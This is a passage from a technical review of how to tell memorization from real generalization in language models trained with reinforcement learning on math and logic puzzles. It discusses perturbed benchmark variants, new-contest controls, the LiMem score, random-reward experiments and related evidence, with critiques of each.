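Deepseek-math-7b-rl did go through reinforcement learning, and its results trend in the same direction. Even if they were statistically clear, they would not show that reinforcement learning was the cause, because DeepSeek had already fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, and supervised training on the same problems could produce the same pattern. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require running the test on the version of the model from just before that stage.

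Of the 18 models, 13 have a positive double difference. Even without MetaMath, the average gap was 3.0 points on the training split and 0.3 on the test split. Huang and colleagues also noticed that the drops come mainly from the training split. This fits mild memorization in several models. But all the models attempted the same problems, as with GSM-Symbolic, so slightly harder variants on the training split would also explain it.

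The test split is also an imperfect control, because its problems and solutions are public. Wu and colleagues found in a contamination audit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete many problems from memory in MATH-500, which is drawn from the test split. The model's instruction-tuned version may have memorized problems from both splits, and the double difference would miss any memorization common to both.

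Mathstral-7B may be an example of memory that carries over to the variants. Its accuracy on the originals was 43.3% for the training split and 27.0% for the test split. On the simple variants it was 42.1% and 27.8%. The model did much better on the training split in both forms, and by similar margins, so the double difference is only 2 points. It may have learned solution paths that still work when the numbers change, or it may have gained skills from training on these problems that happen to suit them. The training-split problems could also be easier, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini each had scores on the two sets of originals that were within about 3 points of each other.

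### Hard perturbations

Hard perturbations can expose a model that applies a memorized method without checking whether it fits.

In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table, and three of them are chosen at random to give presentations. The task is to find the probability that those three are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and 10 of those are consecutive trios (one for each possible middle person), so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12.

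In the hard version, the three people present in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the second presenter sits next to both the first and the third. The three must still sit in consecutive seats, but now the second presenter must be in the middle. That is true of 2 of the 6 possible seating orders, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet determined that the three had to sit in consecutive seats but did not account for their order, and answered 1/12. When Huang and colleagues repeated the question 20 times, it answered correctly half the time, and they attributed 30% of its mistakes to this error.

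For 17 of the 18 models, accuracy was between 10 and 25 points lower on the hard variants than on the simple variants. MetaMath's accuracy fell by less because it was already low on the simple variants. Huang and colleagues highlight drops of 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 points for Gemini-2.0-flash-thinking, which are also measured from the simple variants. Measured from the original problems, the drops are 15.8 and 14.3 points.

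Much of this comes from ordinary difficulty, because the annotators designed the hard variants to require deeper understanding and harder techniques. They raised the degrees of polynomials, made numbers too large for brute force, and removed the symmetries that had made the originals easy.

The double difference supports this interpretation. When it is computed with the hard variants instead of the simple ones, it is positive for nine models and negative for the other nine, with a median close to zero. o1-mini's gap is 14.6 points on the training-split problems and 17.4 on the test-split problems. Memorization of the training split in particular therefore cannot be the main cause of the drops, though models may have memorized problems from both splits.

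Some individual models look different. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 45.1% to 11.0% on the training split and from 24.3% to 8.7% on the test split, so its drop was 18.5 points larger on the training split, with a standard error of roughly 6.6. But both scores ended up near 10%, so the training split had further to fall because it started higher. The losses were much closer as a share of the original accuracy, at 76% and 64%.

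#### What the wrong answers look like

Huang and colleagues also read a sample of 20 errors from each model by hand, and attributed 8 of o1-mini's (40%) and 5 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorization. With samples this small, the true shares could be from about 20% to 60% for o1-mini and from about 10% to 45% for Claude.

The paper's most convincing example comes from o1-mini. The original problem is to find all integers that satisfy an equation, while the hard version changes the equation and requires only the smallest. In 5 of 20 attempts, the model solved the new equation but gave two values, 10 and 13, when the answer was 10. It made no other mistakes. The model may well have been following the original problem's instruction to find every solution, but it may also have been following the many similar exercises with that instruction.

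The round-table mistake is weaker evidence of memorization. A student who has never seen the original problem but knows the standard way to count consecutive seats could overlook the words about order and answer 1/12. A model could misapply the method in the same way without having seen the problem, which would still be a fault in its reasoning.

In an automatic count, 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors on the hard variants matched the answer to the original problem, as did 11 of Deepseek-math-7b-rl's 241. The share was below 10% for 15 of the 18 models. Only one response, from Gemma-2-9b, was identical to the same model's response to the original, so the models very rarely recited a whole solution. Some of the matching answers will be coincidences or misreadings like the one about the round table. Comparing the match rate on training-split and test-split problems would help identify memorized answers,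 since misreadings should be about equally common on both.

Another experiment put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, which roughly imitates a model with a perfect memory of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 83.2% on the simple variants and from 38.7% to 49.5% on the hard ones. o1-mini's accuracy on the hard variants did not change, because it gained 24 correct answers and lost 24 others.

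Huang and colleagues conclude that the old solution helps with some hard variants and misleads the model on others. That is plausible, but some of the changes are probably noise. If a model solves a problem in 75% of attempts, as o1-mini did with the equation, two attempts with the same prompt will produce one right and one wrong answer 37.5% of the time. Running each prompt several times would show how many of the 48 changes were due to the old solution.

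### Testing the model from before reinforcement learning

An evaluator can use the model from before reinforcement learning as the control when they do not know which problems the trained model was trained on, or have no similar problems that were left out of training. If the gap between scores on original and perturbed problems is larger for the trained model, reinforcement learning is a possible cause.

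*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) provides the data for such a comparison. It turns two public sets of contest problems into symbolic templates. AMC23 has 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, and AIME24 has 30 harder ones from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). In one AMC23 problem, Alicia and Beth cycle towards each other from cities 45 miles apart, at 18 and 12 miles per hour, and meet 27 miles from Alicia's city. The template gives Alicia a speed of *x*, between 10 and 20, and Beth a speed of 30 − *x*. The answer is then 45*x* ÷ 30 miles, which is 15 miles when *x* is 10.

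#### Strict and loose scores

Yao and colleagues generate up to five variants from each template and compute two scores. The strict score counts a problem as solved only if the model gets every variant right. The loose score is the average accuracy across variants.

The strict score has the same weakness as the reasoning gaps that Srivastava and colleagues reported, and falls steeply even without memorization. If a model solves each of five variants with an independent probability of 0.8, its loose score is 0.8 and its strict score is

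0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

That is a drop of 59%. With a probability of 0.95 the strict score would be 0.77, and with 0.6 it would be only 0.08. (Real answers to variants of one template are correlated, which makes the drop smaller. A model that always solves 80% of the templates and never solves the rest would have a strict score of 0.8.)

The headline results of *VAR-MATH* are average drops in strict score of 48% on AMC23 and 58% on AIME24 for models with about 7 billion parameters. A later version adds a drop of about 73% on problems from 2025. The abstract describes these as drops for models trained with reinforcement learning, but the published tables yield the 48% and 58% averages only if they include the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which fell by 93% on AMC23 and 69% on AIME24. Without it, the averages are about 39% and 56%.

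#### What the loose scores show

The loose scores are better for detecting memorization because they compare two average accuracies. The table gives these scores in percent for the base model and five further-trained models, with the gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Starting point | AMC23 | Variants | Gap | AIME24 | Variants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | (base model) | 36.9 | 22.7 | 14.2 | 10.8 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
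| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 61.4 | 52.2 | 9.2 | 23.8 | 20.4 | 3.4 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.6 | 54.5 | 11.1 | 34.0 | 22.4 | 11.6 |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned | 58.3 | 49.9 | 8.4 | 15.8 | 13.3 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 73.9 | 72.0 | 1.9 | 41.5 | 39.0 | 2.5 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 78.6 | 75.8 | 2.8 | 40.8 | 40.5 | 0.3 |

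On AMC23, the base model lost 38% of its accuracy, while the five others lost between 3% and 17%. If reinforcement learning had made those five memorize AMC23, they should have lost more than the base model did.

Only SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero were trained with reinforcement learning directly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so they offer the fairest comparison. Skywork and Light-R1 started from a DeepSeek model, which is Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. That fine-tuning may explain their small gaps. Yao and colleagues did not report results for the DeepSeek model, the control needed to check this.

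A smaller gap does not prove that training removed any memories, because SimpleRL-Zoo may simply have become able to solve more of the variants.

Oat-Zero is an exception on AIME24. Its gap is 11.6 points, which is 8.8 points larger than the base model's and also larger as a share of accuracy (34% compared with 26%). But AIME24 has only 30 problems, so 8.8 points is fewer than three problems.

Among the larger models, which one appears to drop more can depend on the scale. Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, fell from 33.4% to 27.2% on AMC23, and SRPO-Qwen-32B, which a different team trained from it with reinforcement learning, fell from 86.7% to 73.8%. The trained model lost more points (12.9 compared with 6.2) but a smaller share of its accuracy (15% compared with 19%). Its drop is also larger on the log-odds scale used in the re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic. DAPO-Qwen-32B, another model trained from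 the same base, lost 6.6 points, close to the base model's 6.2. When two models start from such different accuracies, a conclusion that holds on only one scale is weak.

#### Do the originals and variants match?

The variants cover the same problems as the originals, but Yao and colleagues could not vary 3 of the 40 AMC23 problems and 6 of the 30 AIME24 problems. These unchanged problems cannot show a gap, so if every problem counts equally, the gap on the altered AIME24 problems alone is 1.25 times the gap in the table.

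Some of the altered problems cannot reveal a memorized answer either. One asks for the angle between two lines, and its template changes the slopes but always keeps the angle at 45 degrees. Other templates can reproduce the original numbers. In an AIME24 lottery problem, the player picks from 10 numbers, and the template allows 10 to 20. Both flaws make memorization look smaller than it is. But the lottery template's other values are all larger than the original, which may make those variants harder and could make memorization look larger.

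The base model's accuracy is also uncertain. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested many of the same models, with prompts and settings chosen to suit each one. They measured 56.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AMC23, compared with 36.9% in *VAR-MATH* for the same model on the same 40 problems. This 19-point difference comes from the testing setup alone, and it is larger than any gap in the table. If the setup in *VAR-MATH* held the base model back, the model's 14-point gap may not be typical of what it can do.

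Yao and colleagues also cut off the responses of 7B models at 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words). Light-R1 tends to reason at length. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured its AMC23 score at 90.0% with a limit of 32,768 tokens, compared with 78.6% at the shorter limit. A tight limit could widen the gap between scores on the originals and the variants if the variants need longer calculations. An evaluator who uses the base model as a control should first check that both models work properly on the originals.

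### New contest problems as controls

Problems from a contest held after a model's training data was collected can serve as controls, because the model cannot have memorized them. This works even when outsiders do not know what the model trained on. The Qwen2.5 models, for example, were released after the 2024 AIME problems became public but months before the 2025 AIME, which took place on February 6 and 12, 2025.

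Hochlehnert and colleagues tested a range of models on 30 problems from 2024 and 30 from 2025, averaging the results over ten runs. They report that models trained with reinforcement learning scored much lower on the 2025 problems, and interpret this as overfitting. But the 2025 problems are harder for most models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had no reinforcement learning, fell 12 points, from 20.7% to 8.7%, and SimpleRL-Zoo, which was trained from it, also fell 12 points.

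Comparing how much each model improved on the two contests removes this shared difficulty. The table gives the change in accuracy from the starting model to the trained model, in percentage points. The last column is a double difference, with the 2025 contest as the control.

| Starting model | Trained model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LIMR | 10.0 | −0.9 | 10.9 |
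| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | 7.3 | 0.1 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 10.7 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open Reasoner Zero | 16.4 | 15.7 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | FastCuRL | 7.6 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 8.0 | 0.3 |

Open Reasoner Zero and DeepScaleR improved about equally on both contests, so their gains look like real improvements in skill. LIMR and Oat-Zero improved only on the older problems. Oat-Zero also had the unusually large gap on AIME24 in *VAR-MATH*, while SimpleRL-Zoo, trained from the same base, shows no sign of a problem in either test. The two results for Oat-Zero are not independent, because both rely on its performance on the same 30 problems from 2024, but they agree even though altered versions and new problems are quite different controls.

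A gain that appears only on the older contest could have several causes. The 2024 problems, or close copies, may have been in the training pool. Reinforcement learning may have led the model to recall solutions it had seen in pretraining, as Wu and colleagues found with random rewards. The developers may also have used the 2024 contest to choose between training runs and kept the version that happened to do best on it, which would produce a gain without any memorization.

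Difficulty may not cancel completely either. A model that improves on moderately hard problems may make no progress on very hard ones, and the 2025 contest is very hard for a base model that scores 8.7%. Open Reasoner Zero went from 0% to 15.7% on it, so a model of this size can improve, but some good training methods might still produce no gain.

Small contests also produce noisy scores. One problem out of 30 is worth 3.3 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores from single runs had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on the small test sets. Changing the hardware moved one model's score by up to 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. With ten runs of each test, Oat-Zero's 7.2-point difference has a standard error of about 2 points from random sampling. But more runs don't reduce the uncertainty from the organizers' choice of 30 problems,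 and a gain of 7 points is only about two problems. Pooling several contests from before and after the date would help more than further runs.

Problems that are new to one model may be in a later model's training data. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses 33 problems from the February 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and notes that they reduce the risk of contamination for models whose training data predates the contest. For a model with more recent data, an evaluator needs a more recent contest. The evaluator also needs to check when the data for each stage of training was collected, because a model with an old pretraining cutoff can still be trained on newer problems during reinforcement learning. Even a new problem may closely resemble an old one.

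Combining the two kinds of control would account for the difference in difficulty between contests. An evaluator would write variants of the older and newer problems in the same way, then subtract the gap on the newer problems from the gap on the older ones. The later version of *VAR-MATH* makes this possible because it includes templates for the 2025 AIME. The strict scores show why the subtraction is needed. The average drop was larger on the 2025 problems (about 73%) than on the 2024 ones (58%), although the base model could not have memorized the 2025 problems. If the strict drops mainly measured memorization, the drop should have been larger on the 2024 problems. The drops seem instead to reflect how unreliable these models are on hard problems.

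## Training experiments with known problems and rewards

Researchers who run the training themselves know which problems a model saw and what earned a reward, so they have to guess much less than in benchmark comparisons. However, most of these experiments use small models and artificial tasks, and some use supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

### Puzzles that a program can alter

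Xie and colleagues used Knights and Knaves logic puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from the characters' statements.

In one puzzle, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight, in other words, that they are the same type. If Jacob is a knight, his statement is true, so Oliver is also a knight. If Jacob is a knave, his statement is false, so Oliver is the other type, a knight. Oliver is a knight in both cases, so what he says is true and Jacob is a knave.

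The altered version changes one word of Oliver's statement, so that he says both are knights. Oliver is still a knight for the same reason, but Jacob must now be one too.

The program that makes these changes stores each puzzle as logical formulas and solves it by trying every combination of knights and knaves (4 for two people, 256 for eight). To create a variant, it randomly replaces one person's whole statement or one small part of it, then solves the new puzzle. It repeats this, up to 2,000 times, until it finds a puzzle with exactly one solution that differs from the original's. A memorized answer is therefore wrong on every variant. The same program writes the originals and the variants, so neither set should be much harder on average.

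The program can also change only the language, by using rare names, replacing knights and knaves with saints and sinners, or reordering the statements. These changes do not affect the solution.

### The memorization score

Xie and colleagues combine the results on originals and variants in a memorization score called LiMem:

LiMem = (correct − consistently correct) ÷ total

"Correct" is the number of puzzles the model solves in their original form, and "consistently correct" is how many of those it still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 60 of those 90 after the change, its score is (90 − 60) ÷ 100 = 0.30.

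Unlike the perturbation gap, LiMem is not affected by puzzles that the model solves only in their altered form. If the model in this example also solved the altered forms of 5 puzzles it had originally failed, its perturbation gap would be 90 − 65 = 25 points, but its LiMem would still be 0.30.

This makes LiMem, like the strict scores in *VAR-MATH*, sensitive to ordinary mistakes. If a model has memorized nothing and solves each version of a puzzle with independent probability *p*, its expected score is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is highest (0.25) when the model solves half the puzzles. A score of 0.30 therefore does not mean that the model memorized 30% of the puzzles, and it should be compared with the score on control problems.

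A low score can also mislead, because a model that solves nothing scores zero.

### Memorizing and learning at the same time

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B for 50 epochs and GPT-4o-mini for 5 on puzzles of one size at a time, usually with 1,000 training puzzles. Some runs used only the answers, while others included worked reasoning.

LiMem reached about 0.5 on the eight-person training puzzles, which is more than chance mistakes could produce in the simple calculation above. Scores were generally lower on puzzles outside the training set. Changes to the logic caused more failures than changes to the language.

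But the models also learned to solve the puzzles. Their accuracy on unseen puzzles improved as they memorized more of the training set, and training on puzzles of one size generally helped with other sizes. After fine-tuning on only the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles. It had solved almost none before, and a random guess would be right once in 256 attempts.

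LiMem can rise even while a model's correct answers become more robust. Suppose that early in training a model solves 30% of the puzzles and fails 60% of those once they are changed, for a score of 0.18. Later it solves 90% and fails 40% of those once they are changed, which doubles the score to 0.36. Xie and colleagues observed this pattern in their models. A developer who tracks LiMem should therefore also track accuracy and the share of solved puzzles that the model fails after a change.

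Training on wrong answers gave mixed results. Llama3-8B improved on new puzzles even when every training answer was wrong, which rules out memorized answers as the cause. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the parts of each answer that were still right. But in a five-person puzzle, their method leaves only two roles correct on average, fewer than random guessing would, so some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all the answers were wrong, but it did when no more than half were.

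The researchers also tried to predict which solved puzzles a model would fail after a change, without testing it on the variants. For three-person puzzles, a classifier that used Llama's internal activations ranked a memorized puzzle above a consistently solved one about 70% of the time, compared with 63% for a classifier that used the text. Guessing would achieve 50%, so neither classifier was accurate enough to replace testing on variants.

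### The same score during reinforcement learning

In *Logic-RL*, a different team (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured LiMem during reinforcement learning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles involving three to seven people. The grader gave 2 points for a completely correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for a missing or unreadable one. It also added or subtracted 1 point depending on the format.

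The run lasted 3,600 steps with a batch size of 8. The paper does not give the number of epochs, but if each step used eight puzzles, the run made 28,800 draws from the pool, or about six epochs.

The model became much better at new puzzles, which it could not have done by only memorizing the training answers. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 99% on three-person puzzles and from 2% to 80% on seven-person puzzles. On eight-person puzzles, which were not in the training pool, it rose from 1% to 67%.

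To measure LiMem, the team either replaced one person's statement or changed the order of the statements. In one example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight. In the altered version, she says that Oliver or Zoey is a knight, which changes the correct answer for Oliver from knight to knave. Reordering the statements leaves the answer the same.

The team compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on short correct solutions sampled from the original model. Fine-tuning improved test accuracy slightly, while LiMem on the training puzzles rose quickly. Reinforcement learning improved test accuracy much more, and LiMem rose only a little or fell. Xie, Gao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning memorizes while reinforcement learning generalizes. They plotted these results without listing the values, so the exact size of the difference is unclear.

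A small fall in LiMem could come from the model's higher accuracy alone, even if it had memorized nothing. The expected score, calculated as *p* × (1 − *p*) from the published accuracy for each puzzle size from three to seven and then averaged, is about 0.12 before reinforcement learning and 0.08 after it. The fine-tuned model started from an average accuracy of about 17%, and at that level even a modest improvement raises the expected score. Measuring LiMem on untrained puzzles would show how much of the fine-tuned model's increase came from memorization, but the comparison reports it only for the training puzzles.

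The two methods also used different training data. Fine-tuning could use only puzzles that the original model sometimes solved, and it favored short solutions. Reinforcement learning kept producing new solutions, which grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000. The extra length may have given the model room to check its work. A fairer comparison would use the original model fine-tuned on a large set of solutions from the reinforcement-learning run. If that model also had a low LiMem, the quality and variety of the solutions would explain the low score better than the training method would.

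*Logic-RL* also reports improvements in mathematics, which the model had not practiced in this training. Relative to its starting level, accuracy rose by 125% on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 and by 38% on AMC problems from 2022 and 2023. But Wu and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-7B, a closely related model, was given the first 60% of each AMC question they tested, it could complete about a third of the questions word for word. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better recall of problems seen in pretraining.

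### How far "reinforcement learning generalizes" applies

Experiments on other tasks support the claim that reinforcement learning generalizes better than fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a navigation experiment in which the directions changed from absolute ("north") to relative ("left"). Accuracy per step started at 80.8%, then rose to 91.8% after reinforcement learning but fell to 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning. *Jigsaw-R1* (2025) also found that fine-tuning usually generalized less well than reinforcement learning on visual jigsaw puzzles, including when the fine-tuning data came from selected model solutions.

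However, the difference may depend heavily on the fine-tuning data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reproduced fine-tuning's failures on Sokoban, a box-pushing game, and General Points, a card game. Early in training, the models followed altered instructions well, but they quickly lost this ability. The paper traces the problem to training with a single fixed prompt, which could teach a model to associate certain words with certain actions.

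Theoretical work also suggests that the results of fine-tuning depend on the training data. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) shows that, in a simplified path-finding task, a fine-tuned model learns which steps appear together in its training data and misses connections absent from that data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, also for a simplified model, that fine-tuning generalizes to solution methods that appear often enough in the training data.

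*Logic-RL* is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a small model to solve one family of puzzles without relying heavily on memorized answers. It does not show that this would hold with many more passes over a much smaller set of puzzles, or with problems whose rules are harder to learn. Its authors say they have not yet tested whether the results hold for large-scale mathematics or programming.

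### Recognizing a question from its beginning

A model is unlikely to recall newly generated puzzles from pretraining, but it may recall problems from public benchmarks. Wu and colleagues ran their partial-problem test on six benchmarks before any reinforcement learning.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent. LiveMathBench is the newer benchmark mentioned earlier.

| Benchmark | Finished the question exactly, given 60% | Answered correctly, given 60% | Answered correctly, given the full question |
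|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 72.2 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 43.4 | 53.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 2.9 | 14.7 |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

On the 2024 AIME problems, the model got 4 of 30 right whether it saw the full question or only the first 40%. On the 2025 problems, it got 5 right with the full question and none with the first 60%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the 2024 result.

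The test works best on a base model without a chat template, the standard formatting that marks the user's message. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, adding the template reduced its accuracy from 53.6% to 20.2%. Later training can also hide recall. Qwen3-14B-Base, a newer base model, completed 43.6% of MATH-500 questions exactly, while the chat version completed 7.4%. The chat version may still have the questions memorized but tend to respond to the partial text instead of continuing it.

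### Random and inverted rewards

Wu and colleagues' comparison of correct and random rewards also included two rewards for wrong answers. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Reward | What earns it | MATH-500 | New arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | A right answer | Accuracy rose | Steady improvement |
| Random | A coin flip | Accuracy rose | Unstable, with little improvement |
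| Common mistake | The model's most frequent wrong answer | Accuracy rose | Unstable, with little improvement |
| Inverted | Any wrong answer | Not reported | Performance collapsed |

Random rewards improved Qwen's results on MATH-500 but not on the new arithmetic problems. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute the MATH-500 gains to recall. If the gains had come from Qwen's existing skill at mathematics, random rewards should have helped with the new arithmetic too.

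However, learning the prompt format explains much of the improvement. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 72.2% of MATH-500 without a chat template but only 50.6% with one. Training used the template, so the model could gain more than 20 points just by getting used to it. Wu and colleagues observe that the apparent gains mostly return the model to its original score without the template. A developer should therefore measure the starting model with its best prompt format before attributing an improvement to new skill or recall.

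Random rewards can still change a model in a consistent direction because of how GRPO limits each update. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the limits are 20% above and below a token's old probability. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4. Random pushes up and down roughly cancel, and the limits act equally in both directions. For one at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit has any effect, so the token's probability tends to rise.

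This can strengthen memorized answers, which often have high probabilities. But it also strengthens answers that are probable for other reasons, so the mechanism alone does not prove that the model is recalling memorized answers.

### Is the new arithmetic a fair substitute?

Wu and colleagues created RandomCalculation, a dataset of arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. A program builds the expressions from whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes. The team trained separate models on 5-step and 10-step problems, using 700 problems of each length for training and 300 for validation.

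Many of the answers have long decimals, so a model would rarely earn a reward that required an exact match. Wu and colleagues instead used a reward that depends on how close the answer is:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(*d*, 1) − 0.5 × min(*d* ÷ |*b*|, 1)

Here *b* is the correct answer and *d* is the distance between it and the model's answer. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) One 5-step problem has an answer of 8586.000365, of which 45² + 81² contributes 8586 and a complicated fraction contributes only 0.000365. A model that ignored the fraction would earn a reward of about 0.9998. A rising reward therefore shows that the model's answers are getting closer to the correct ones, but not necessarily that it is doing every step.

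After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. This is good evidence that it learned something useful about problems it could not have seen before. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not pass the same threshold, which suggests that Qwen's stronger mathematical ability also mattered.

But RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. It gives the full calculation, while a competition problem requires the solver to find a method. The rewards and starting accuracy also differ. If random rewards encourage a habit that helps with competition problems, such as writing out code, that habit may be less useful for arithmetic. The experiment makes general mathematical strength a weaker explanation for the gains on MATH-500, but some explanations other than recall remain possible.

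Wu and colleagues also compared each model's solutions before and after training, using a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on the arithmetic problems. The higher overlap on MATH-500 is consistent with the model repeating solutions it already knew, but the two kinds of problems might produce different amounts of overlap even without memorization.

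LiveMathBench is a closer substitute for MATH-500 because its problems are also mathematical questions written in words. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* reports a small improvement on LiveMathBench after training with misleading rewards, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Better formatting could explain this, so some of the improvement on MATH-500 may have the same cause.

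MATH-500 problems with changed numbers, like the variants in *VAR-MATH*, would make an even better test. If random rewards improved accuracy on the original problems much more than on equally hard variants, recall would be the most likely explanation.

### Looking for the shortcut inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* examines how training with misleading rewards changes Qwen2.5-Math-7B internally. The model has 28 layers, each with a feed-forward block. The researchers compared questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards with questions it got right both times. They treated the change from wrong to right as evidence that the model had recalled the answer.

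The researchers first copied internal activations from the trained model into the original model, one layer at a time, to see which layers' activations restored the correct answers. Copying from the feed-forward blocks worked well through layer 20 but much less well after that. Other measurements showed that the processing of the two groups of questions diverged most around layers 18 to 20. They conclude that these layers trigger the recall and that later layers adapt to it.

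To test this, they restored the original weights in the feed-forward blocks of layers 18 to 20 while leaving the rest of the trained model unchanged. Accuracy on the newly solved MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. Restoring layers 21 and 22 instead lowered it by 6 points. Accuracy on the questions the model had always solved barely changed.

The groups of questions are less clear-cut than they seem, though. The original model scored 78% in this test on the newly solved MATH-500 questions, even though the researchers had chosen them because it had previously got them wrong. Its answers evidently varied between tests, so it may have got some questions wrong at first and right later by chance. More generally, a model could start solving a question after training because of recall, better formatting or a real improvement in reasoning.

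The MinervaMath results raise a similar problem. Restoring layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on its newly solved questions from 88% to 72%, a larger drop than on MATH-500. The researchers treat MinervaMath as contaminated, but Wu and colleagues found that the model could complete only 0.4% of the benchmark's questions when given the first 60% of each. If the model had not memorized these questions, the layers must also affect something other than recall.

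The researchers then ran a more selective test, halving the activity of 50 neurons in layer 19 only when a classifier found signs of recall there. The classifier triggered this change on 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 questions, and 19 of the 128 answers became wrong. It never triggered the change on 30 AIME 2025 problems or 100 LiveMathBench problems.

This suggests that some correct answers depend on the neurons the researchers identified, but 109 of the 128 remained correct. The shortcut may involve other parts of the model, or many of those answers may not have depended on recall. The classifier might also detect the style of MATH-500 instead of memorized answers. Testing the classifier on altered copies of the same questions would help distinguish these explanations.

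The evidence also comes mostly from one family of models. A smaller Qwen2.5 model showed a similar pattern, but the effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B, and copying activations in that model did not reveal the same middle-layer pattern. A developer therefore could not assume that layers 18 to 20 play the same role in another model. The model probably learned the study's answers in pretraining, so the study does not show where a model would store solutions learned from an RLVR task pool.

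## Training runs that repeat a small set of problems

Developers reuse problems because they have too few good ones, so they need to know how often a model can train on the same problems before it starts to memorize solutions. Results vary widely. In one experiment, clear overfitting appeared at 100 passes over the problem set. In another, a model attempted a single problem more than a million times and still did well on other problems.

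### When a solved problem stops driving the update

Most of these experiments used GRPO. Suppose seven of eight rollouts for a problem are correct. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, which gives these advantages:

- each correct rollout: (1 − 0.875) ÷ 0.33 ≈ +0.38
- the wrong rollout: (0 − 0.875) ÷ 0.33 ≈ −2.65

When seven of eight rollouts are correct, the one wrong rollout counts as much as the seven correct ones together. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and this part of the update stops. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, keeps raising the probability of the training text as long as that probability is below 100%.

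However, a model that solves a problem in 99% of its attempts will still fail at least once in about 8% of groups of eight, and each of those groups produces an update. The effect of these rare failures depends on the version of the algorithm. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) uses one that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages above would be +0.125 for each of the seven successes and −0.875 for the failure. Their total size is then 56% smaller than in a group that is half right, but only 34% smaller with the division.

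Other parts of a run can also cause overfitting. The pool usually still contains problems that the model solves only some of the time, and updates from those problems change the weights it uses for all of them. Some training programs add a bonus for token entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next word or word-piece, and this bonus keeps changing the weights after the advantages reach zero. The grader usually checks only the final answer, so the reasoning can get worse without lowering the reward. The advantages for a problem also stay at zero only once the model solves it every time, and by then it may already have memorized the answer.

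### The same amount of training from fewer problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested repetition directly. They kept the total amount of training data fixed and changed how often each problem recurred:

number of different problems × passes over them = total data

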